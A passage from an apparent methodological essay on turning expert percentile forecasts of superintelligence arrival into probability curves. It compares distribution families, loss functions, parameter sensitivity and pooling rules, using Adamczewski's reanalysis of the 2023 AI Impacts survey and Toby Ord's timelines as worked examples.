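Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 AI Impacts survey is the most thorough check on the practice. He objected to the gamma distribution because it has only two parameters, so it cannot in general pass through three stated points, and because none of the earlier analyses had given a reason for choosing it. He knew of no strong argument for any other family either.

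He then looked at how the least-squares fits went wrong. When the gamma distribution could not match an answer, the fit tended to match two of the points and miss the third badly, instead of missing all three by a little. In the worst cases among respondents who named years, the badly missed point was always the 10% or the 90% one, never the 50%. One respondent had put a 90% chance at 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, a factor of 777, though the change may look modest on a chart.

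For short windows, the misses at the 10% points are more worrying. In another of his examples, the fitted odds at the 10% point were off by a factor of 13. If the curve was too low there, it gave about 0.8% where the respondent had said 10%, and the fit lost the respondent's only estimate for the near future.

Least squares allows this because it counts a gap of ten percentage points as equally bad anywhere on the scale. Adamczewski recommends *log loss* instead:

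−Σ [p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

Log loss is smallest when the curve's probability equals the stated one, and it rises steeply when the curve turns a small chance into a tiny one or a likely event into a near-certainty. Least squares penalizes moving a 50% answer to 60% and moving a 90% answer to 99.98% almost equally. Log loss penalizes the second move about 27 times as much as the first, a figure calculated by counting only the increase above the smallest possible loss. When he refitted the gammas with log loss, the extreme misses disappeared. He estimated informally that least squares had produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers and that most of the others were close to the log-loss fits.

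He also replaced the gamma with flexible curves of his own design that pass exactly through all three of a respondent's points. But the combined curve for the whole survey hardly moved when he switched the loss function, and hardly any more when he switched to the flexible curves. The Weibull and the generalised gamma, which adds a third parameter to the gamma, made little difference either.

### Large for one forecaster, small for the average

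Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why the effect on the combined curve is so small, but suggests that most of the fits may have been acceptable to begin with. Errors in opposite directions will also partly cancel. The wide disagreement among respondents is another reason, and it matters more for short windows.

The table shows the chance three invented forecasters give to superintelligence arriving in the first year, under each of three distribution families. Each forecaster's quartiles are at half and double their median. The second forecaster's forecast is the reference forecast.

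| Forecaster's median | Lognormal | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 8 years | 2.2% | 3.6% | 5.8% |
| 32 years | 0.04% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Average | 9.1% | 9.7% | 10.7% |

The Weibull figure is 2.7 times the lognormal one for the second forecaster and more than thirty times for the third, but the averages across all three differ by less than a fifth. Most of the average comes from the first forecaster, whose stated point at exactly one year fixes the probability whichever family is fitted. The same happens in a survey with enough respondents who expect superintelligence soon, because the people who contribute most to the near-term average are those who stated near-term probabilities. Taking the median instead of the mean would give the second forecaster's figure, which still differs by a factor of 2.7 between the two families.

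A small effect on a survey average therefore doesn't imply a small effect on one person's forecast or on a single published set of percentiles. The second row applies to those cases.

Adamczewski's test does not resolve the question for one-year windows, even in the survey. He compared whole curves on charts and tabulated the dates at which the combined forecast reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. A change in the first-year probability from 2% to 4% would double it, but would be almost invisible on a chart spanning 0 to 100% and many decades.

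Suppose one respondent gave exactly the median fixed-years answers for HLMI (10%, 30% and 50% within 10, 20 and 40 years), and an analyst fits three distribution families so that each curve passes through the first and last points. The curves agree closely at 20 years, giving between 24% and 26%, though all fall short of the stated 30%. For the first year after the survey, the lognormal gives 0.03%, the log-logistic 0.3% and the Weibull 0.5%. The highest is fourteen times the lowest, and none of these figures should be treated as the respondent's opinion about the first year.

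### Curves that pass through every point

Adamczewski's flexible curves are proprietary. He has published the fitted results, so others can check the survey analysis, but not the full method. Decision analysts have developed open alternatives. *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions*, by Keelin and Powley (2011), introduced a class of curves that take the stated percentiles as inputs. Keelin (2016) introduced the *metalog*, a flexible extension of the logistic curve that can be unbounded or have a limit at one or both ends. Its parameters can be calculated from formulas, without the usual search for the best fit. Hadlock and Bickel (2017), in *Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distributions*, developed curves that pass through any symmetric set of three percentiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th, within limits that the user chooses.

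Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, show what using these involves. They asked 582 AI researchers and 825 members of the US public when AI systems with subjective experience will exist. They had planned to fit gammas, but gave them up because two parameters could not reproduce three answers. Instead, they tried four kinds of curve in order and kept the first that came close enough to all of a respondent's points:

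| Curve, in the order tried | Respondents it fitted |
|---|---|
| Metalog with a lower limit at zero | 812 |
| Johnson curve (fixed-probabilities answers only) | 18 |
| Mixture of three skewed bell curves | 90 |
| Shifted lognormal | 194 |
| None of them | 109 |

The metalog worked for about two thirds of respondents, and 9% were left out because no distribution fit their answers. Most of the curves counted as fitting if they came within one year of each stated date. That is strict for a median in 2050, but it would let the 25th percentile of the reference forecast move from 4 years to 3 or 5. The mixture has twelve parameters to set from three answers, so many versions of it would have passed the test while giving different probabilities for the first few years.

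Requiring a curve to pass through every stated point is a sensible minimum, but curves that do so can still give different probabilities for the first year. Fitted to the reference forecast with a lower limit at zero, the metalog is exactly the log-logistic in the first table, and the Johnson curve is exactly the lognormal. Both reproduce 25%, 50% and 75% perfectly, but they give 3.6% and 2.2% respectively for the first year. A metalog without the lower limit also passes through all three points, but it puts 1.6% before the forecast date. Once that is removed, it gives under 2% for the first year.

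A less obvious problem with a shifted curve is that it can start too early or too late. The shifted log-logistic, which *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses to turn experts' three percentiles into a full curve, can match any three points, although Adamczewski knew of no three-parameter formula that could. Its third parameter slides the whole curve earlier or later, so the fit determines when the curve starts. For the reference forecast, it happens to start at zero. If the forecaster had put the 25th percentile at 5 years instead of 4, with the rest unchanged, the curve would start at 3.2 years and give superintelligence no chance of arriving in the first three. With the 25th percentile at 3 years, the curve would start more than 5 years before the forecast date and put about 10% of its probability before that date. The shifted lognormal starts at the same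 dates, so an analyst who uses either curve should check the starting date before using it for near-term probabilities.

One can also smooth the data instead of fitting a formula. *Forecasting AI Progress* did this with LOESS, which draws a curve through the answers by fitting a small stretch at a time, without assuming an overall shape. This works for a survey with many respondents but not for one person's three points, and no smoothing method can supply answers for years before the earliest one respondents mentioned.

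Statisticians have long known that a few stated points don't determine a distribution. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) considers an expert who has stated only a median and quartiles. Infinitely many curves fit those values, and the paper's three examples differ widely in their tails. Asking the expert further questions can help to distinguish between them, but practically any symmetric curve with one peak still fits once the paper allows for some imprecision in the answers.

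An analyst can quickly rule out some of those curves by checking the probabilities they give for tomorrow or next month before trusting them for next year. For example, a Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with extremely heavy tails, can replace the normal inside the lognormal and still pass through all three points of the reference forecast. The resulting curve gives a 10% chance of arrival in the first year, but it also gives a 2.8% chance of arrival on the first day, which a forecaster who said "25% within four years" is unlikely to have meant.

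### Two humps

All the families in the first table have at most one peak. A forecaster who is torn between two accounts of the future may need a curve with two. Perhaps one laboratory's current programme is about to succeed, and if it isn't, the field needs ideas that nobody has yet. The natural way to write this down is a *mixture*:

F(t) = w F₁(t) + (1 − w) F₂(t)

Here w is the probability that the first account is true, and F₁ and F₂ are the curves conditional on the first and second accounts.

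Suppose the forecaster gives 10% probability to the first account, in which arrival takes about a year (a lognormal with a median of 1 year and σ = 0.3), and 90% to the second (a lognormal with a median of 9.3 years and σ = 0.89). The resulting density has a sharp peak just before the end of year 1, a dip around year 2 and a lower, broader peak around year 4. The mixture gives 25% within 4 years, 49% within 8 and 75% within 16. These figures are as close to the reference forecast as anyone's stated percentages are likely to be to their real opinion. The mixture gives 5.5% for the first year.

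Now suppose the forecaster thinks the current programme needs about three years instead of one, and is a little surer of the timing (a median of 3 years and σ = 0.15). The probabilities at 4, 8 and 16 years hardly change, because the early 10% still arrives almost entirely before the end of year 4, but the probability of arrival in the first year falls from 5.5% to about 0.5%.

| | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
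|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early hump near year 1 | 5.5% | 13.7% | 19.1% | 25% |
| Early hump near year 3 | 0.5% | 3.8% | 14.1% | 25% |

One belief, about how long a particular programme still has to run, accounts for a tenfold difference in the probability of arrival in the first year. The forecaster may hold that belief quite firmly and could have stated it in a sentence, but an analyst cannot recover it from the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles with any distribution family or loss function. An analyst who can still reach the forecaster would learn more by asking for the probability of arrival within one year than by refining the fit.

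## How much the parameters matter

An analyst who has settled on a distribution family still has to set its parameters, and the percentiles that determine them are rough. A forecaster who says "8 years" might have said 7 or 10 on another day. Keeping the family fixed at the lognormal shows how much such differences matter:

F(t) = Φ(z), where z = ln(t/m) / σ

For the reference forecast, the median m is 8 years and the spread σ is 1.03.

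Changing m alone stretches or compresses the whole curve in time. Toby Ord's 2026 Forethought essay, *Broad Timelines*, describes this pattern in 2023 forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but Ord found that all three curves had the same kind of shape, "just stretched differently".

Changing σ alone widens or narrows the distribution, which can be measured by the ratio of the 90th percentile to the 10th. The lognormal fitted to the reference forecast has its 10th percentile at 2.1 years and its 90th at 30, a ratio of 14. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, a July 2026 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Ord put the ratio at about 20 for Kokotajlo's latest forecast and about 30 for his own. Raising σ to 1.3 gives the reference forecast a ratio of 28, which is wide but within the range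 of real forecasts.

The table shows the calculated chance of arrival for several settings, with the reference forecast in the first row.

| Median | σ | 10th to 90th percentile | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 1.03 | 2.1 to 30 years | 2.2% | 8.9% | 32% |
| 6 years | 1.03 | 1.6 to 22 years | 4.1% | 14.3% | 43% |
| 10 years | 1.03 | 2.7 to 37 years | 1.3% | 5.9% | 25% |
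| 8 years | 0.8 | 2.9 to 22 years | 0.5% | 4.2% | 28% |
| 8 years | 1.3 | 1.5 to 42 years | 5.5% | 14.3% | 36% |
| 6 years | 1.3 | 1.1 to 32 years | 8.4% | 19.9% | 44% |

Moving the median from 8 years to 6 almost doubles the chance for the first year and raises the five-year chance by a third. Widening the spread (σ) to 1.3 multiplies the first-year chance by two and a half but adds only four points at five years. The two changes have the same effect at about two years. The spread matters more over shorter periods and the median over longer ones. People who argue publicly about timelines mostly discuss the median, so they can overlook the spread, which matters more for the coming year.

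Rounding alone can greatly change the first-year probability. If the reference forecaster rounded the 25th percentile to the nearest year, "4 years" could mean anything from 3.5 to 4.5. A lognormal fitted to the 25th percentile and the median gives a first-year probability of 4.5% if the 25th percentile is 3.5 years and 0.7% if it is 4.5 years.

### The derivatives

The derivatives of F show why the two parameters behave differently:

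∂F/∂(ln m) = −φ(z) / σ

∂F/∂σ = −z φ(z) / σ

φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. The first derivative is always negative, because a later median lowers the probability of arrival by any given date. The second depends on the sign of z. Before the median, z is negative and the derivative is positive, so a wider spread raises the probability. At the median it has no effect, and after the median it lowers the probability.

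For the reference forecast, the derivatives give the following effects of small changes:

| Change | Effect on the 1-year chance | Effect on the 5-year chance |
|---|---|---|
| Median 1% earlier | +0.05 points (2.3% of its value) | +0.35 points (1.1% of its value) |
| σ 1% larger | +0.10 points (4.8% of its value) | +0.16 points (0.5% of its value) |

At one year, both effects are smaller in percentage points, because the probability is already small, but larger relative to that probability. For windows well before the median, a small error in either parameter therefore causes a large relative error in the result, and the relative error grows as the window shrinks. At six months, widening σ from 1.03 to 1.3 multiplies the probability by almost five.

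Dividing one effect by the other shows that a 1% change in σ moves F(t) by ln(m/t) times as much as a 1% change in the median, m. This factor exceeds 1 when t is less than m/e, or about 37% of the median. With a median of 8 years, F(t) is therefore more sensitive to σ than to the median for any window shorter than 2.9 years. The factor is exact only for small changes, which is why the larger changes in the previous table have equal effects nearer to two years.

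### More uncertainty, same median

If the median stays the same, more uncertainty about when superintelligence arrives means a higher chance of arrival in the next few years, although people often treat uncertainty as a reason to expect it later. Widening the reference forecast to σ = 1.3 while keeping the median at 8 years raises the chance for the first two years from 8.9% to 14.3%. The total for the first eight years is still 50%, so the extra 5.4 percentage points come out of years 3 to 8.

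Widening a forecast can lower the near-term chance of superintelligence if a quantity other than the median is held fixed. The next table shows three ways to widen a forecast from σ = 1.03 to σ = 1.3.

| Held fixed | New median | 1 year (was 2.2%) | 5 years (was 32%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (8 years) | 8 years | 5.5% | 36% |
| Mode (2.8 years) | 15.1 years | 1.8% | 20% |
| Mean (13.6 years) | 5.8 years | 8.8% | 45% |

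The second row describes a forecaster who starts from a most likely date and then allows for things going wrong. Most of the extra uncertainty is about delays, so the median moves from 8 to 15 years and the near-term chance falls. The first row describes a forecaster who keeps the same median but now trusts the reasoning behind it less, and so allows more for both earlier and later arrival. Either forecaster might say "I'm quite uncertain", so an analyst who hears it needs to ask whether the forecaster still stands by the most likely date or the median.

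Ord argues in Forethought's essay that lasting disagreement among experts should lead people to hold a broad distribution rather than a short or long timeline. Someone who takes this advice but keeps their median at 2050 must give more probability to the next few years than before.

### Ord's own forecast

Ord's forecast is a good test of these calculations because he gave more numbers than a lognormal needs. He forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He told 80,000 Hours that this is "somewhere towards superintelligence". His median is 2038, about 12 years after the forecast. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100, so he gives a 10% chance within 3 years and a 90% chance within 100. Separately, he puts the chance within five years at about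 1 in 5.

The table shows what happens when a lognormal matches different pairs of these points.

| Points matched | σ | 1 year | 3 years (stated: 10%) | 5 years (stated: about 20%) | Median (stated: 12 years) | 90th percentile (stated: 100 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile and median | 1.08 | 1.1% | 10% | 21% | 12 years | 48 years |
| Median and 90th percentile | 1.65 | 6.7% | 20% | 30% | 12 years | 100 years |
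| 10th and 90th percentiles | 1.37 | 1.9% | 10% | 18% | 17 years | 100 years |
| 10th percentile and 5-year chance | 1.16 | 1.3% | 10% | 20% | 13 years | 59 years |

The curve through the 10th percentile and the median gives 21% within five years, very close to the 1 in 5 he stated. Replacing the 10th percentile with the 90th, which falls in the 22nd century, raises that to 30%. The second curve also gives 20% within three years, where he said 10%, and 6.7% in the first year, six times the first curve's figure.

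There are two good reasons not to let the late percentiles determine the early probabilities. First, a forecaster may have thought much less about the late tail than about the early dates. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord, worried that the AI Futures Project's forecasters had spent far more time modelling fast scenarios than slow ones and might have added the late dates without much thought. Second, the late tail can depend on different events. Ord argues that a forecast should say when such AI *will* exist, not when it *could*, so a moratorium on building it counts as a delay. A long moratorium could push the 90th percentile back by decades while barely changing the probability for the coming year.

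Fitting the late percentiles can also make the near-term chance too low. Ord told 80,000 Hours that Kokotajlo's latest forecast gives a 10% chance within nine months, 50% within about four years and 90% within 14. A lognormal through the median and 90th percentile gives only 7.8% for the first year, less than Kokotajlo gives for the first nine months. A lognormal through the 10th percentile and median gives 14% for the first year.

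The best way to estimate near-term probabilities is to fit the curve to the lowest stated percentile and the median, or to the two lowest points if the forecaster gave more than one below the median. The analyst can then use the late percentiles as a rough check or fit a separate curve to the late tail.

The results depend heavily on the lowest percentile, and in the interview Ord couldn't quite remember his own. He first said his interval was something like two years to more than 100, then settled on three to 100. Moving the 10th percentile from three years to two, with the same median, raises the first-year chance from 1.1% to 3.8% and puts the five-year chance at 27%. His separate estimate of "1 in 5" fits a 10th percentile of three years better, which is a good reason to ask forecasters for a number they haven't used to draw the curve.

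Agreement at five years doesn't confirm the figure for one year, though. A log-logistic curve through the same 10th percentile and median gives 20% within five years, which matches Ord's statement at least as well as the lognormal does, but 1.9% within one year. Ord's other remarks don't settle the one-year figure either. He says he can't rule out arrival within nine months but doesn't think it likely. The first curve in the table gives a 0.5% chance of arrival within nine months and the second gives 4.7%, and both figures are consistent with that remark.

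### Limits that hold without a family

Some conclusions don't require a formula at all. The stated 25% within four years leaves anything from 0 to 25% for the first year, but a single judgement about whether the early years are more or less likely than the later ones narrows this considerably:

- If the density rises over the four years, year 1 is the least likely of them and gets at most a quarter of the 25%, which is 6.25%.
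- If the density falls over the four years, year 1 is the most likely and gets at least 6.25%.

The same reasoning works for other windows. While the density rises, F is convex, so it curves upwards and stays below a straight line from 0 to the stated point. The upper limit for two years is therefore 12.5%. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) defines a distribution with a single peak as one whose F is convex before the peak and concave after it.

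A forecaster may find it easier to think about the hazard than about the density. Someone who thinks each year without success brings researchers closer believes in a rising hazard. That is a weaker assumption than a rising density, and it gives a slightly looser limit for year 1:

1 − 0.75^(1/4) = 6.9%

If a forecast's density is rising, its hazard must be rising too, but the hazard can also rise while the density falls.

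The reference forecast also gives F(8) = 50%. The 6.25% limit on year 1 therefore holds for any single-peaked curve that matches both of the forecast's stated points, wherever the peak is. Suppose year 1 had more than 6.25%. Years 2 to 4 would then average less than 6.25% each, while years 5 to 8 average exactly 6.25%. The density would have to fall and then rise again, which requires two peaks. In the earlier table of six families, only the exponential exceeds this limit, and it doesn't match the stated 25%.

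There is no matching lower limit. A forecaster could believe that superintelligence is impossible in the first year and likely in the fourth, and still have a curve with one peak.

A range of 0 to 6.25% is precise enough for some decisions. Suppose a precaution is worth taking only if the chance of arrival in the first year is above 10%. The whole range is below that, so the decision doesn't depend on the distribution family. If the threshold is 2%, the range extends both below and above it, and the analyst needs to know more. *Generalized Chebychev Inequalities* describes a general framework for bounding expected values when an analyst knows only a few percentiles or other limited facts about a distribution.

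### Which extra question to ask

Asking "What is the chance that it arrives within one year?" narrows the range most, because the answer replaces the whole range with a number. Asking about the late tail would barely narrow it. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* notes that statisticians sometimes ask for the 90th percentile to learn about a distribution's tails, but that helps with the early tail only if the distribution is symmetric, and forecasts of superintelligence usually aren't.

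However, people may answer questions about small probabilities badly. According to *Assurance for clinical trial design with normally distributed outcomes* (2017), calibration studies tend to find that experts do worse as the percentiles get more extreme. The study still used its expert's 5th and 95th percentiles because, in its authors' experience, experts may find moderate percentiles harder to judge. A direct answer of 2% is therefore useful, but an analyst should check it against something the forecaster finds easier to judge.

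One check is to ask for the probability that superintelligence arrives within two years. Suppose the reference forecaster gives 10% and thinks the density rises until year 4. Year 1 can then have at most half of that, or 5%. It must have at least 2.5%, because years 3 and 4 together have 15%, an average of 7.5% each, and year 2 can't have more than that average while the density is rising.

Another check is to ask how likely year 1 is compared with year 4, which avoids asking for small probabilities. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes a method that uses similar judgements. Experts rate how plausible particular values are, and the method fits the density to those ratings instead of fitting F to percentiles. If the reference forecaster says that year 1 is a third as likely as year 4, and that the chance never falls from one year to the next over that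 period, the chance for year 1 must be between 2.5% (if years 2 and 3 are as likely as year 4) and 4.2% (if they are only as likely as year 1).

If the forecaster's direct answer falls outside these limits, at least one of the answers is wrong, and only the forecaster can say which. In the clinical-trial method, the interviewer shows the expert the fitted curve and lets them adjust it until it seems to represent their opinion reasonably well. For a forecast of superintelligence, the interviewer should show the implied chance for the first year as a number as well as on a chart.

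## Combining several forecasters into one curve

Fitting gives one curve per forecaster, but a decision-maker who has consulted several people needs a single probability, so someone has to choose a rule for *pooling* the curves into one. The choice of rule matters most for short windows. Five common rules, applied to the same three forecasts, can give first-year probabilities ranging from 0.4% to 3.4%.

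### Five rules and three forecasters

Dora, Emil and Freya are three invented forecasters of superintelligence. Their curves are lognormal with σ = 1 and medians of 4, 8 and 32 years respectively. (Emil's curve is nearly the same as the one fitted to the reference forecast.) The probability of arrival within one year is 8.3% on Dora's curve, 1.9% on Emil's and 0.03% on Freya's. These and all later figures for the three are calculations.

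Adamczewski divides pooling rules into vertical and horizontal ones. Vertical rules combine the forecasters' probabilities for a given date, while horizontal rules combine the dates by which their probabilities reach a given level, such as 10%.

The *mean of probabilities* is the simplest vertical rule:

(8.3% + 1.9% + 0.03%) / 3 = 3.4%

This is the right answer for someone who thinks that one of the three forecasters has the correct curve and has no idea which.

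The *median of probabilities* is the middle value, Emil's 1.9%. It would stay the same if Dora's and Freya's numbers changed, as long as one remained above Emil's and the other below. The rule therefore assumes that how far an extreme forecast is from the rest carries no information.

With an odd number of forecasters, taking the median of their dates for each probability gives the same curve as taking the median of their probabilities for each date. Adamczewski observed this in the survey data and suspected a theorem, but had no proof. It follows from the fact that a forecaster gives at least 10% by a certain date exactly when that forecaster's 10th percentile falls on or before the date. If two of three forecasters meet one condition, the same two meet the other, so the median probability reaches 10% at the median of the 10th-percentile dates. With an even number, people usually average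 the two middle values, and the two curves can then differ slightly.

The *geometric mean of odds* starts by turning each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). It multiplies the odds together, takes the cube root (for three forecasters) and turns the result back into a probability:

(0.0903 × 0.0191 × 0.00026)^(1/3) = 0.0077, or 0.8%

Because this rule multiplies forecasts, lowering one from 1% to 0.1% changes the result by about the same factor as lowering it from 10% to 1%. The rule therefore assumes that forecasters mean very small numbers literally.

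*Averaging percentiles* combines the curves horizontally, by averaging the forecasters' dates at each percentile. The three medians average 14.7 years and the three 10th percentiles average 4.1 years. The resulting curve gives a 0.4% chance for the first year. Averaging the logarithms of the dates instead gives a pooled median of 10.1 years and a first-year chance of 1.0%. Both versions assume that the forecasters are making errors around a common answer, which probably lies between their dates.

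| | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 8.3% | 24% | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Emil | 1.9% | 8.3% | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| Freya | 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 24% |
| Mean of probabilities | 3.4% | 11% | 25% | 45% | 64% |
| Median | 1.9% | 8.3% | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| Average of log-years | 1.0% | 5.3% | 18% | 41% | 68% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8% | 4.2% | 16% | 40% | 69% |
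| Average of years | 0.4% | 2.3% | 10% | 27% | 53% |

The highest pooled figure is nine times the lowest at one year but less than twice the lowest at eight years. The median is below the mean at first and rises above it after about four and a half years.

Taking the geometric mean of odds gives nearly the same result as averaging log-years because each forecaster's log-odds rise almost linearly with the logarithm of time. The two methods would give identical results if the forecasters' curves were log-logistic with equal spread, meaning that each forecaster's odds were exactly (t/m)^b, where m is that forecaster's median and b is the same for everyone.

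### Which forecaster moves the result

Dora's forecast accounts for 81% of the pooled 3.4%. The mean for Emil and Freya alone is under 1%. The next table shows the pooled chance for the first year after changing one forecaster's median at a time.

| Change | Mean | Median | Average of log-years | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Dora's median from 4 years to 2 | 8.8% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
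| Emil's median from 8 years to 6 | 4.0% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Freya's median from 32 years to 100 | 3.4% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.15% |

If Freya changed her forecast from 32 years to 100 years, or even to "never", the mean would still be 3.4%. The geometric mean of odds would fall to a fifth of its value if she changed to 100 years, although both forecasts effectively rule out arrival next year. The median depends entirely on Emil's forecast and doubles when he moves it by two years.

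The mean of n forecasters' probabilities is at least the highest individual probability divided by n. If one person in a group of ten gives 50%, the pooled figure is at least 5%.

### Arguments for and against

That floor is good if the early forecasters know something the others don't, but if they are careless, the mean keeps their mistakes in the result. If 99 of 100 people in a survey give 0.5% for the coming year and one enters 100% by accident, the mean is 1.5%, three times what nearly everyone said.

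The mean has a practical advantage for window probabilities because an analyst gets the same number whether they average the forecasters' curves and then subtract, or subtract first and then average the windows. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.4% for the second year if the analyst combines the curves first, but 3.1% if they subtract first.

Adamczewski argues for the geometric mean of odds because the ordinary mean is insensitive to differences between small probabilities. Two forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, and two of 0.1% and 10% average 5.05%, so a tenfold difference between the low forecasts barely changes the result. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% for the first pair and 1.0% for the second. Another advantage is that if a discovery doubles every forecaster's odds, the pooled odds also double, whereas under the ordinary mean the pooled odds for Dora, Emil and Freya rise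 by a factor of 1.93.

Adamczewski cautions that the geometric mean of odds makes sense only if extreme forecasts should be taken at face value, and they may just be overconfident. This objection is serious for the first year, because Freya's 0.03% comes from the far tail of a lognormal curve. A log-logistic curve with the same quartiles would have given her about 0.35%. The geometric mean of odds therefore brings back the dependence on the distribution family that averaging over forecasters mostly removes.

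The standard defence of averaging percentiles is *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013). It proves that averaging percentiles gives the same mean date as averaging probabilities, but a lower variance. For the three forecasters, the mean date is 24 years away under both methods, and the standard deviation is 32 years when averaging percentiles and 46 when averaging probabilities. In tests on economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation, averaging percentiles did better than averaging probabilities.

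Those economists forecast the same quantities every quarter, learn the results soon afterwards and mostly disagree by a percentage point or two. Much of their disagreement is probably noise, and averaging dates or quantities is a sensible way to remove it. Dora and Freya's disagreement more likely comes from rival accounts of what is still missing from AI. One account implies superintelligence in about 4 years and the other in about 32. The average median of 14.7 years matches neither account, and the narrow curve around it leaves out most of the early probability that Dora's account implies. The mean of the probabilities therefore seems the best choice for superintelligence. The median of the probabilities is also useful, since a large gap between it and the mean shows that the near-term figure comes from a minority whose reasons need checking.

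### Mean and median in the AI Impacts survey

The published results of the AI Impacts surveys use the mean of probabilities. Adamczewski recomputed the 2023 results with the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), full automation of labour (FAOL) and four individual occupations. The median curve always starts below the mean curve, later overtakes it, and is more concentrated.

The early gap does not depend on the fitted curves, because it is already there in the answers of the respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years:

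| Chance within | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI: 10 years | 18.3% | 10% |
| HLMI: 20 years | 34.7% | 30% |
| HLMI: 40 years | 54.6% | 50% |
| FAOL: 10 years | 6.0% | 0% |
| FAOL: 20 years | 12.3% | 2% |
| FAOL: 50 years | 24.7% | 10% |

For HLMI, the mean is almost twice the median at 10 years and only a tenth higher at 40. For FAOL, opinion is so divided that neither is close to many people's forecasts. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of the fitted curves give very low probabilities and a minority give high ones. By 2080 and 2100, the curves form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty. The median passes the mean only by 2200.

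The other rules don't work on these data. Averaging percentiles, for example, puts the date for a 10% chance of FAOL 508,000 years away, because a few entries are enormous.

The geometric mean of odds fails because so many probabilities are 0 or 1. A single 0 makes the product 0 however confident everyone else is, and a 0 together with a 1 makes it undefined. Some of these values are rounding errors in the fitted curves. A computer can store a probability of 10^(−18), but it rounds 1 − 10^(−18) to 1, so very high probabilities become 1 sooner than very low ones become 0. Better software could fix the rounding, but it wouldn't change the answers of the many respondents who typed 0% or 100% themselves.

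Adamczewski tried *winsorising*, which means replacing the most extreme values with a less extreme limit. He found, informally, that raising all probabilities below 10% to 10% and lowering all those above 90% to 90% makes the geometric mean of odds roughly match the ordinary mean. He considers this much too drastic, since half the respondents had explicitly given dates for 10% and 90%.

Winsorising is even less suitable for the next few years, because the pooled probability can never fall below the limit. The analyst's choice of limit therefore largely determines the answer. Dora, Emil and Freya's pooled probability rises from 0.8% to 1.2% with a limit of 0.1%, to 2.5% with a limit of 1%, and to 10% with a limit of 10%.

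### Where "10% by 2027" came from

Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continues undisrupted. They did not ask respondents about 2027. To get that date, they fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers, averaged the curves at every date with equal weight on the two question formats, and found the date when the average curve reached 10%.

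The respondents who gave probabilities had no date before 2033 to consider, and their mean for that year was 18%. Spread evenly over the ten years, this puts 6–8% before 2027 or by its end, depending on how one reads "by 2027". For the overall average to be 10%, the respondents who gave dates must have averaged roughly 12–14%. (These are calculations, and the real split depends on the gamma curves.)

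Yet the median respondent in that second group gave a 10% chance of HLMI only by late 2028. The people who expected HLMI very soon pulled the average up. The 15th-percentile answers were 2 years for a 10% chance and 7 years for a 50% chance. Someone who gave both answers would be at 20–28% by 2027, assuming a straight line between the two points.

Median pooling would have given a later date than 2027. One group's median reaches 10% five years after the survey, in late 2028, and the other's reaches it after ten, in late 2033. The median of all respondents must lie between the two group medians, so it reaches 10% between those dates. "10% by 2027" is therefore a fair statement of the average probability, but not of what a typical respondent believed.

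### Merging the two questions

AI Impacts reports the results for tasks (HLMI) and occupations (FAOL) separately, but the HLMI figures get most of the attention. Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that gave at least one of the two figures, six of which gave only HLMI. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) acknowledges that its headline date left out the FAOL answers "biasedly".

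Adamczewski regards the two questions as different wordings of the same question. He pooled both sets of answers, weighted them equally and took the median. The table compares his curve with the published ones.

| Curve | Pooling rule | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean | 2027 | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean | 2037 | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both merged | Median | not given | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

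(The FAOL median of 2116 is the figure from Grace and colleagues. Adamczewski's own table has 2110 for the same curve.)

Nearly all of the 26-year delay in the 50% date, from 2047 to 2073, comes from merging the questions, not from switching from the mean to the median. Adamczewski notes that his method gives almost the same median year as the published one for each question on its own.

The pooling rule has a large effect on the early dates, such as the 20% date, but little effect on the date that most people quote. If an analyst merged the two questions but kept the mean, straight lines between the published points would put the merged curve at 20% in about 2036, five years later than for HLMI alone. Adamczewski's curve, which uses the median, reaches 20% in 2048. The switch to the median accounts for most of those twelve additional years, and his flexible curves contributed little.

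The same straight-line method gives a merged mean of about 6% by 2027, compared with 10% for HLMI alone. A user who sees no good reason to prefer the question about tasks over the one about occupations should probably start from the merged figure.

A single curve also doesn't show how much the respondents disagree. Adamczewski's merged curve gives 20% for 2048, but a quarter of the fitted individual curves are below 1% for that year and another quarter are above 60%.

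### The fourth survey

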